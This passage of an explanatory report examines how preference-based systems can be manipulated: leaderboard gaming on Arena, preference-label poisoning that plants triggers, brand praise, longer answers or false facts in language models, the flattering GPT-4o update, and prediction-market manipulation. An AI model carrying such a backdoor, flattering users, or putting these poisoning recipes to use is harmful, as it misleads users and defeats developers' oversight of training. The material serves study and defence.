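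Ten duplicates of a typical model would add about 36,000 battles to the original 100,000, since the average model in the data had about 3,600. Ordinary visitors would cast those votes, but someone would have to get ten near-identical models onto the site. The gains on a live site would probably be smaller, because copying a battle record also copies any luck in it. Real duplicates would collect new votes, in which lucky results would partly even out.

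Entrants also affect each other's ranks even when nobody plans it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one developer's whole family of models and refitted the scores, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Claude models had the strongest influence, probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken part in about 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Removing the same number of random battles also moved models, so part of the effect is noise. But for 38% of the models, the presence or absence of one particular rival made more difference than removing random battles could.

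### Choosing prompts

Models differ in the languages and tasks they handle well. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to different groups of Arena votes, using about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. In the rankings for single language families, the top five models overall were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall rank. One of them, Grok-4, came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

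Some of that variation must be due to chance. The study fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes spread over 52 models give each model fewer than two battles on average. However, the scores were much more spread out in groups based on language than in randomly chosen groups, which suggests the differences are partly real.

In strategic prompting, a person asks questions in an area where the target model is strong and then votes honestly. They don't need to know which models are answering, because the target will win more often than usual. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by finding the language in which each target ranked best and adding as many as 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. The largest gain was again 15 places. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts. Adding as few as 500 prompts moved some models. When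 the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and maths instead of by language, models still rose by up to 14 places.

The language results probably overstate what a real campaign could do. The simulation used any language with at least 20 battles, and turning 20 battles into 10,000 means repeating each vote 500 times, so a few lucky wins can make a model look much stronger than it is. The researchers' regression fits this explanation, since the best predictor of a large gain was having few battles in the target's best language. A real campaign would have to collect new votes, and the target's win rate in those votes would reflect its true ability. Luck is a weaker explanation for the 14-place gain, because groups based on the type of task probably contain far more battles.

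Adding models and choosing prompts together raised one model by 45 places in a list of 55, more than the sum of the largest rises from each method alone. Only nine models rose by more than ten places. The models that hardly moved tended to be far below the next model up, or to have few rivals within the 50 points above them. When the researchers enlarged the set of votes but kept the added share constant, each method became slightly more effective.

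### Copies as lottery tickets

Strategic nomination exploits disagreement among voters. Hays and colleagues showed that submitting copies can help a developer even if all voters share the same taste, because every score is partly luck. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it holds five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%.

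Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. A copy also competes against the models already on the list, including the original, which may raise or lower their scores. This new-competitor effect can hurt the developer, but it shrinks with more votes, roughly in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. The paper's main theorem shows that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer benefits from submitting one more copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of topping a leaderboard the developer cares about.

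To estimate the gain, the researchers treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes from them. Some models gained seven places or more when one extra copy was entered, counting only the better-placed of the two. The gains were largest on specialised lists such as coding, where the average pair of models had fewer than 30 votes, and much smaller on the main text list. The best models gained little, partly because they were already near the top.

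Under the paper's remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models in advance. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match the higher-ranked model's. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and by chance one copy scores 1,190 and the other 1,215. Under the usual rules, the developer has a model at 1,215. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it keeps the 1,215 only if it ranked that copy first; otherwise both copies end up at 1,190. The developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so on average its best score is no higher with two copies than with one. The site doesn't need to work out which entries are copies.

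In the simulations, this rule removed almost all of the gain, although the new-competitor effect still lifted a few models by up to about two places. It also brought the ranking closer to the true order, unless the developers' own rankings were badly wrong. But developers may have reasons to misreport. A developer that hopes to lead the list of open models might place its open model above a stronger closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's rank. Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the developer's order wherever the votes already clearly separate two models.

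A harder problem is that the analysis assumes all models enter at once. On a live site, a developer could submit copies one at a time, check each score, and rank each new copy first among its own models until one scored well by chance.

### Private variants

Hays and colleagues also assume that every copy appears in public, whereas Arena lets developers test unreleased models in private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this practice favored a few large companies. They analyzed about 2 million battles and 243 models. In early 2025 they counted 10 private variants from Google on the main leaderboard and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seldom showed one of Cohere's models.

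Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to see how much private testing could help. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. At the highest daily rate they recorded, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. A model that appears more often gets a more precise score, and its developer receives more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without any announcement, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names.

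LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of these criticisms.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Testing many variants can add about 100 points | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades with new votes |
| Identical copies received different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
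| A few large companies had special access | Any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine since January 2025 |
| The testing policy was secret | The policy had been public since March 2024 |
| Open-source models made up less than 9% of the total | The share is 40.9% if it includes models with open weights, such as Llama |
| Large companies' models appear too often | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience |
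| Training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate | The experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, not votes on Arena |

The two sides give nearly the same figures for open models. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, a total of 38.6%.

LMArena was right to dispute the 100-point figure. The simulated gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and the paper reports about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is plausible. If 50 identical copies each received 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, the luckiest would on average score about 14 points too high. But even 11 points is more than the 7 that separated first and second place in November 2026. New votes dilute this advantage,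 but perhaps only after the developer has announced its launch-day rank.

The reply about overlapping intervals does not address the criticism. Singh and colleagues had submitted the same model twice, so they knew the two copies were equally good. They objected that a developer could keep the luckier score and discard the other.

If the variants really differ, picking the best one raises the score permanently. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. The public benefits only to the extent that Arena's voters want what other users want. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) complained that LMArena's first replies had avoided the issue of developers picking their best-scoring variants. He wanted a note beside each top model showing how many variants its developer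 had tested and how the others had scored.

### Llama 4 and the present rules

The best-known case had come a few weeks earlier. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch announcement of 5 April, advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The downloadable version was a different model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

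The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons in the published battles, and that the downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The votes may all have been sincere, but they measured a model that the public couldn't download.

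Arena's current policy requires a developer that wants a score at launch, before its model is generally available, to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

Developers may still test several variants in private, and they may withdraw one before its test is complete. Arena shares those results only with the developer. If a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 LMArena promised a similar label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes had come in. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but has no stated vote threshold.

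Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It has not adopted their proposals to publish every private test score and to set a fixed limit on the number of variants tested at a time, such as three. Its policy also doesn't require the note that Willison wanted.

### Particular needs and deliberate campaigns

Rules about entrants don't determine what visitors may ask. A Hungarian who asks about Hungarian tax law and votes for the better answer is using the site as intended. Someone who does the same 500 times to raise one model's rank is manipulating the ranking, even if they honestly prefer every answer they vote for. The difference is whether they would have asked the questions without a ranking to influence, which is rarely clear from the site's records.

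The undistorted ranking is also hard to define. Arena's overall list averages over whatever its visitors ask, and nobody chose that mix of prompts as the right one. If a popular newspaper in Budapest recommended the site, the extra Hungarian prompts could shift the ranking as much as a coordinated campaign would.

Discarding unusual groups of prompts would protect the existing mix but hurt people with particular needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant for college applicants that learns from its users' preferences. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who depend on it. A leaderboard that filtered out clusters of similar prompts could similarly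 hurt specialists and speakers of small languages, because their honest questions form such clusters.

Separate rankings avoid some of this conflict, because extra Hungarian prompts would then mainly affect a Hungarian list. Moondra and colleagues recommend a small set of rankings instead of one. In their data, five rankings together accounted for 96% of votes at a level of accuracy that the overall ranking reached for only 21%. The comparison favors the set of five because a vote counts as a success if any of them predicts it, and even a ranking paired with its exact reverse would do well on that test.

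Some cases would be unclear even if the site knew everyone's motives. A developer whose model is strong in Hungarian might invite its Hungarian customers to try Arena. The customers would have real questions and vote honestly, but the developer would have invited them because their votes were likely to help its model.

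## What false preference labels do to a trained model

Unlike leaderboard votes, which affect a model's reputation, training labels affect what it writes. The number of false labels an attacker needs depends largely on what they want to change. They may want to make the model worse or more harmful on every subject. A narrower aim is to bias it on one subject, such as by making it praise a brand, or to give it a single habit, such as writing longer answers. The attacker may also want a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger word that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears in a prompt, while the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

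How many false labels an attacker needs depends on the aim. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels, and on every subject the raters picked the better answer 75% of the time. An attacker who wants to erase that preference on every subject has to flip 25,000 correct labels, which leaves the better answer winning half the time. If 1,000 of the comparisons concern one subject, erasing the preference there takes only 250 flips, or 0.25% of the data. If the attacker uses a nonsense word as a trigger, there are no honest labels to outweigh, because no honest rater saw a prompt containing that word. Real reward models don't separate subjects this neatly, because they generalise from one to another, but the experiments broadly fit this pattern.

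The effect also depends on what the attacker controls. A rater who writes the prompt as well as choosing between answers can pick the subject or insert a trigger. Someone who contributes to a public dataset may be able to write the answers too.

### General damage

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried to make Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, more harmful in general. They used DPO to train it on 42,537 comparisons in which raters had picked the less harmful of two answers, taken from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Flipping a quarter of the labels, chosen for their influence on training, made the model about as harmful as flipping half of them at random. Flipping half at random is an extreme case because the labels then carry no information about which answer raters preferred.

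A group that supplies a quarter of all labels is hardly a small minority, but a smaller group can still do partial damage. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), flipping 5% of the labels raised the share of harmful answers from 7% to 14%, even though the flips weren't meant to make answers harmful.

### A bias on one subject or habit

Wang and colleagues tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more because AI companies commonly charge by length. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, by RLHF on a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. The attacker could only flip labels. After 5% of the labels were flipped to favor the longer answer, the model wrote more than an unaltered version on 73% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). Flips that favored exclamation marks, a more visible habit, raised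 their frequency in the answers from under 2% to 76%.

These results apply to an attacker who can see the whole dataset and pick the most useful labels. A group of paid raters who voted for the longer answer would be closer to the study's comparison case, in which the researchers picked the 5% at random from comparisons that the shorter answer had won. In that case, 57% of answers were longer and the average was 74 tokens. Harmful answers also doubled, so the cruder attack had a weaker effect on length and a more noticeable side effect.

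*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a more powerful attacker, one who could add new comparisons to the training data. The researchers used a language model to write answers that praised or criticised a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, and added comparisons containing these answers to two public datasets. One dataset came from Reddit and used the site's up and down votes as labels. They added 3,500 comparisons to make up 1% of a set of 349,000, and 2,000 to make up 4.6% of a set of 44,000. They then trained FLAN-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters.

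The experiments covered six targets, each with praise and with criticism, on both datasets. In 18 of the 24 cases, the model mentioned the target in the intended tone in at least 10% of its answers, and the share rose with further training. It was easier to make the model praise a target than criticize it. In ten of the twelve cases with praise, the model mentioned the target in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question. Any user would notice a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in every reply, but the developer's usual check on the reward model would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%.

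### A hidden trigger

The best-known trigger experiment is Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They used about 42,000 Anthropic comparisons, the same set Pathmanathan and colleagues used later, to train the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. Their attacker was a rater who wrote harmful prompts, added a secret word at the end and marked the more harmful answer as the better one, but had no control over the answers.

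The reward model was easy to corrupt. Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 73% to 43% when the prompt contained the secret word. Altering 5% cut it to 28%. Without the word, accuracy stayed at about 74% throughout, so a test on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the problem.

The finished language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. After reinforcement learning against the altered reward model, the trigger had no clear effect until 5% of the comparisons were false, ten times the share that corrupted the reward model. This threshold was about the same for both model sizes. An attack limited to one topic, murder, succeeded at 3% but carried over poorly to other topics. With twice as much training, 3% was also enough, but the effect was weaker.

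### Why the second stage weakens some effects

In reinforcement learning, the language model learns only from answers that it writes itself. The reward model may give a harmful answer the highest score, but that score has no effect until the language model writes such an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts out writing one for every thousand prompts that contain the trigger, and that training uses each prompt once. With 212 such prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 19%. With 2,127 prompts, which is 5% of the data, it is 88%. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that more altered prompts help the model find the behaviour that earns the high score.

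The penalty for drifting from the starting model also makes the attack harder. Under the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(difference in reward / β). To reach even odds, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.1% therefore needs a reward 6.9β higher than the other answers', while one that starts at 5% needs a reward only 2.9β higher.

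This helps to explain why later training strengthened the bias in *Best-of-Venom*. The developer first trained the language model to imitate the preferred answers, including the planted ones, so it had already begun to mention the target before the reward model was used. The developer then ran three rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest reward. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of mentioning the target, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 32 will mention it, and a corrupted reward model will tend to select that answer. In the experiment, the attack succeeded in every case where the imitation stage had pushed the rate of mentions above 5.3%.

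When Baumgärtner and colleagues scored the same answers with a clean reward model, it seldom picked one with the planted content until most of the 32 answers contained it. A developer can therefore weaken this kind of attack by collecting the data for the two stages from different sources.

### What changes with DPO

In DPO, each label acts on the language model directly, so there is no separate reinforcement stage in which an effect could be lost. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that 0.5% of the labels was enough in their own trigger experiments, compared with 4–5% when they picked the labels at random.

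The 0.5% figure depends on the measure used. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the model scored 3.42 with 0.5% of labels chosen for their influence and 3.43 with 4% chosen at random. On the other measure, which used a clean reward model, the 0.5% chosen for their influence had a smaller effect, scoring 2.46 against 3.02 for 4% chosen at random and 4.26 for 5%.

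Choosing the labels also required a model already trained on the clean data, which a rater would not have. The most influential labels for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the study's two other models, so an attacker couldn't reliably find them with a substitute model either. Raters who can't choose labels this way would need about the same share of false labels as in RLHF. So there is little evidence so far that a group of ordinary raters could corrupt DPO more easily than RLHF. The trigger had a larger effect when β, which sets the strength of the drift penalty, was smaller.

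The table brings these experiments together.

| Aim | Study | Model and training | What the attacker controlled | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers everywhere | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, DPO | Labels | 25% chosen, or 50% at random |
| Longer answers | Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, RLHF | Labels | 5% |
| Praise or criticism of a target | Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, RLHF | Labels and answers | 1–5% |
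| Hidden trigger | Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B, RLHF | Prompts and labels | 5%, or 3% for one topic |
| Hidden trigger | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Prompts and labels | 0.5% chosen, or 4–5% at random |

All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Rando and Tramèr found no sign that their 13-billion-parameter model resisted better than their 7-billion-parameter one, but that is weak evidence about models many times larger.

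### What theory says about the number of labels

Experiments can show that a given number of false labels was enough in one case. Three recent theoretical papers analyze how many an attacker needs in general to make training end at a chosen target. To make the problem tractable, the results described here assume that each answer is represented by a fixed list of numerical features and that training adjusts only the weight on each feature. In a real language model, training usually changes the features as well.

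Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who knows everything about the training and adds new comparisons, with full control over the answers. For RLHF with a drift penalty and one answer to each prompt, they proved that the smallest successful attack needs no more than

(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.278

additions, rounded up. Here n is the number of honest comparisons, ‖ω‖ is the size of the reward weights that would produce the target, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. If ‖ω‖ is 1, the bound comes to about seven additions for every honest comparison. The experiments succeeded with a few for every hundred, so this guarantee is very loose.

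A lower bound would reassure a developer more, because it rules out successful attacks below a certain size. Nika and colleagues proved one for DPO, but the formula subtracts n, the size of the honest dataset, from a quantity that doesn't depend on n. When the honest dataset is large, the bound is negative and doesn't rule out any attacks. The paper's main theorems show that adding comparisons in proportion to the original dataset is enough for an attack to succeed, though later work has described the paper as showing that an attacker needs to add that many.

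Flipping labels is more restrictive than adding comparisons, because the attacker has to work with the answers already in the dataset. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the smallest number of flips that produces a given reward model. Their result rests on the same balance as a leaderboard fit. Let φₙ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison n. At the best fit,

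Σ (yₙ − pₙ) φₙ = 0,

so the labels affect the reward model only through the totals Σ yₙφₙ, one total for each feature. On a leaderboard, the corresponding totals are the models' wins.

Different sets of flips can produce the same totals, and therefore the same reward model. Suppose the reward model's only feature is length. Flipping one comparison between answers that differ by 100 words has the same effect as flipping ten comparisons between answers that differ by 10 words. When labels far outnumber features, many sets of flips are equivalent, and some are much smaller than others. The last layer of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so the 42,537 Anthropic comparisons would supply about ten labels per feature.

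Kusaka and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the smallest set of label flips an attacker needs. In their experiments, their method reduced the number of flips most when there were few features relative to labels. Flip counts from earlier experiments may therefore overstate how many an expert attacker would need. But they assumed that the attacker can see every label, and they treated labels as probabilities that the attacker can shift by fractions, whereas a real label must choose one response or the other.

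In May 2026 came a lower bound for flips under DPO. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, showed that reaching a target exactly takes at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where g is the combined pull of the honest data, measured at the target. Training stops where all the pulls balance. To make it stop at the target, the attacker has to cancel g, and one flip can cancel no more than 2β of it. The bound assumes that some set of flips can reach the target at all, and finding out whether one exists is itself a hard computing problem. (In October the same researchers published *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, which uses this property to limit the effect of the most influential labels.)

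The bound helps show whether the share or the absolute number of false labels matters. In the earlier example, 750 of the 1,000 labels on one subject were correct. That is 250 more than an even split, so the attacker has to flip 250 labels to reach even odds. With 10,000 similar comparisons, the attacker has to flip 2,500, which is the same share. More honest labels on other subjects add little to g and offer little protection. If honest raters never label a subject, the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of labels, however large the rest of the dataset grows.

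### How few people it takes

Five per cent of the labels may come from far fewer than 5% of the people. If the 40 or so contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT had all done equal amounts of work, two of them would have supplied about 5% of the labels, the share used to plant a trigger in Llama 2. Work is seldom spread that evenly. In a 2022 Anthropic project in which paid workers tried to provoke harmful answers, about 50 of roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attempts.

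The labeling also takes a modest amount of work. At two minutes per comparison, one person could label 212 comparisons, enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model, in about seven hours. The 2,127 needed to corrupt the language model would take 71 hours, just under two weeks of full-time work. A large developer may have far more labels, but it may also collect them in separate batches for each language or specialist field. A handful of people who label most of the data on Hungarian law, for example, could change the model's answers on that subject while supplying a tiny fraction of all the labels.

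A lone attacker also has a harder job when different people write the prompts and judge the answers. In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same worker did both, which their attack required. They point out that an employer could split the two tasks. The attacker could then no longer be sure of labelling the prompts that contain the trigger. Employers can also test raters by slipping in comparisons with known answers, but this catches someone who lies about everything more easily than someone who lies about one subject.

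### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users who rate a product's answers far outnumber paid raters, and the developer knows much less about them. The flattering ChatGPT update mentioned earlier is the best-documented case of user ratings changing a widely used model. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

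OpenAI explained in May 2025 that the reward based on these ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

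A small group could hardly have caused such a broad change of tone, because its ratings would have been a tiny share of the total. The episode is still relevant to organised voting because it shows that user ratings can affect a major product within a single update, and that the usual checks can miss the result. A bias on an obscure subject would be harder to notice than flattery, which users complained about within days.

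### Planting facts with votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could plant a false fact this way. The user could write prompts and rate the answers but not write them. The prompts led the model to give either a true statement or a false one, and the user upvoted the false one. Most of the tests used Zephyr 7B, a small open model, and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers instead of pairs. The training set had 2,000 ratings, 200 of them false.

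One of the false facts concerned an invented animal called a wag. On two-option questions, the model chose the statement that wags exist 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

A two-option question can overstate how far a model has adopted a false claim, because a model that is only unsure will pick the false statement half the time. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about what a wag was, the model gave its original answer, even after training on up to 5,000 ratings with as many as 40% of them false. The false news also had no effect on answers to open-ended questions in those tests. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them false, 16% of the answers contained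 the planted claim.

Insecure code was the exception. After only 200 false ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. The researchers suggest that making a model favor something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a fact that contradicts what it has learned. This fits the earlier explanation of why rare answers are hard to reinforce, because careless code is common on the internet, so it was probably a likely answer from the start.

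The same study also tested an attacker who can write the answers. The researchers put false question-and-answer examples directly in the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples, and the model repeated the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and 93% of open ones. The ordinary user's attack barely affected the open questions, so results from attackers who write their own answers are weak evidence of what users can do by voting.

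The effect was also much weaker with DPO. The paper calls it comparable, but reports 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. With 100 false ratings about the financial news among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. However, the honest ratings came from a general dataset, and few of them can have concerned that headline, so they did little to counteract the false ones. The 2026 bound also implies that a roughly fixed number of false ratings is enough in that situation. If thousands of real users had been asking about the same news and marking the false headline down, the 100 false ratings would have had much less effect.

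The researchers had no access to the filters that companies apply to user feedback. Their experiments show that false ratings can plant some kinds of content in small open models, but not that the same votes would remain in the training data for ChatGPT or Claude.

### Training on Arena's data

When Singh and colleagues studied Arena in 2025, a developer that hosted its own model could record every prompt the model received. Other developers could request 20% of the data from their models' battles, including the votes.

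To see how useful the data was, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts that Arena collected, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
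|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the Arena data made the model much better at Arena-style prompts but did not improve its general knowledge. Part of the gain may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The gap between 23.5% and 49.9% is too large to be explained by the AI judge's preferences alone, though LMArena fairly objects that such a judge is not the same as Arena's voters.

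The experiment included no false votes, and nobody has published a test of how false votes on Arena would affect a model trained on them. The effect would probably depend on the campaign's purpose. People who vote for one model to raise its rank mostly reward the way it already writes, so its developer would learn little new from their votes, though a rival that trained on the same battles might come to imitate that model's style. A group that voted for whichever model mentioned a particular claim or brand would produce labels much more like those in the experiments on planted bias.

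## When false trades persist in prediction markets

In a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, anyone who notices that a false trade has distorted a price can profit by trading the other way. Nobody makes money by correcting a false vote or label. Much of the older economic literature concluded that the chance to profit makes market manipulation short-lived, but the largest experiment on the question found that small false trades can still affect prices two months later.

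### How a wrong price offers a profit

In the simplest contract, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share pays the reverse. If "yes" shares sell for 55 cents, people read the price as a 55% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% values a "no" share at 50 cents and can buy one for 45. Buying "no" shares pushes the "yes" price down, and this trader can expect a profit from buying more until that price reaches 50 cents.

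That trader may still lose the bet. Arbitrage, in the strict sense, carries no such risk. If a second site sells yes shares in the same event for 50 cents, a trader can buy a yes share there and a no share on the first site for 45 cents. The pair costs 95 cents and pays $1 whatever happens, so the trader needs no opinion about the event. This works only if both sites list the same question under the same rules and their combined fees are less than 5 cents. Many questions have only one market, where the price moves back only if somebody will bet on their own judgement.

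How much that person can earn depends on how much money it takes to move the price. On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, traders buy from and sell to each other. Manifold, a site with thousands of smaller markets, uses a program that holds a reserve of both kinds of share and trades with anyone. If the reserve contains y yes shares and n no shares, the price of yes is n / (n + y), and every trade has to leave the product y × n unchanged. Economists call this the constant product rule. (Manifold uses a more general version, which is identical for markets that open at 50%.)

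Suppose the reserve starts with 100 yes shares and 100 no shares, so the price is 50% and the product is 10,000. A buyer pays 10.55 units of currency for yes shares. The program turns the money into 10.55 yes shares and 10.55 no shares, adds both to the reserve, and gives the buyer yes shares until the product is 10,000 again. The reserve then holds 90.45 yes shares and 110.55 no shares, which makes the price 55%. The buyer has received 20.10 yes shares (100 + 10.55 − 90.45).

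If 50% was the right price, those shares are worth 10.05 on average, so the buyer's expected loss is only 0.50. A second trader can restore the price by paying 9.55 for 20.10 "no" shares, with an expected gain of 0.50. That trader will either gain 10.55 or lose 9.55, with even odds. The expected gain is small for that risk, especially as the trader can't collect until the question is settled.

| Price moved from 50% to | Cost of moving it | Expected gain from moving it back |
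|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 55% | 10.55 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 22.47 | 2.06 |
| 70% | 52.75 | 9.11 |

A trader's gain from correcting a price grows roughly with the square of the error and in proportion to the reserve, so traders have much less reason to correct small errors than large ones. If researching the true probability costs 50 units, correcting a 5-point error pays only when the reserve holds at least about 10,000 shares of each kind.

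### The Manifold experiment

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such distortions last. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold to three groups. In the first group they bought YES shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought NO shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they made no trades. They recorded each market's price hourly for 30 days and again after 60 days.

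Manifold had about 10,000 active users at the time. They traded in Mana, a currency they could buy at 100 to the dollar and donate to charity at the same rate, but couldn't cash out. The site also ranked users by earnings. Its prices were still fairly accurate. Events priced at around 40%, for example, had happened about 40% of the time. Automated traders were already searching the site for mispriced markets.

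The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices in the yes and no groups. If other traders had fully corrected for the bets, the gap would have closed.

| Time since the bet | Gap between the groups | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Because the assignment was random, either the bets or chance must have caused the gap. Chance is unlikely even at 60 days, when the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 to 8 points. But that interval is too wide to show whether prices kept reverting after the first month. Excluding the 46 markets that had already settled, the 60-day gap was 5.9 points. Rasooly and Rozzi had expected much more reversion and had chosen the sample size to detect a gap of only 3 points after a week.

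In their theoretical model, prices don't return all the way for two reasons. One is that traders disagree and have limited money. In a simulation, 11 traders with 100 units each held beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider then pushed the price from 50% to 55%. The optimists sold some of their yes shares and the pessimists bought more no shares, but the price fell only about 40% of the way back. Each trader adjusted until more risk wasn't worth taking, and the outsider's shares remained as an extra bet on yes.

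The other reason is that traders learn from prices. In the model, a trader who sees a price p revises an earlier belief π to

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ measures how much the trader relies on the price. With λ at 0.2, someone who believed 50% and sees 55% moves to 51%. With λ at 1, everyone adopts the new price as their own estimate and nobody corrects it. A false trade therefore lasts partly because other people mistake it for information.

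The model also predicts which markets are harder to move. Prices should revert further where there are more traders, since they have more money between them, and where people have other grounds for their beliefs. Prices should revert sooner in busy markets because traders revisit their positions more often. Rasooly and Rozzi compared how far prices had reverted after one week in different kinds of market.

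| Feature of the market | Reversion with more of it | Reversion with less of it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Total trading so far | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |

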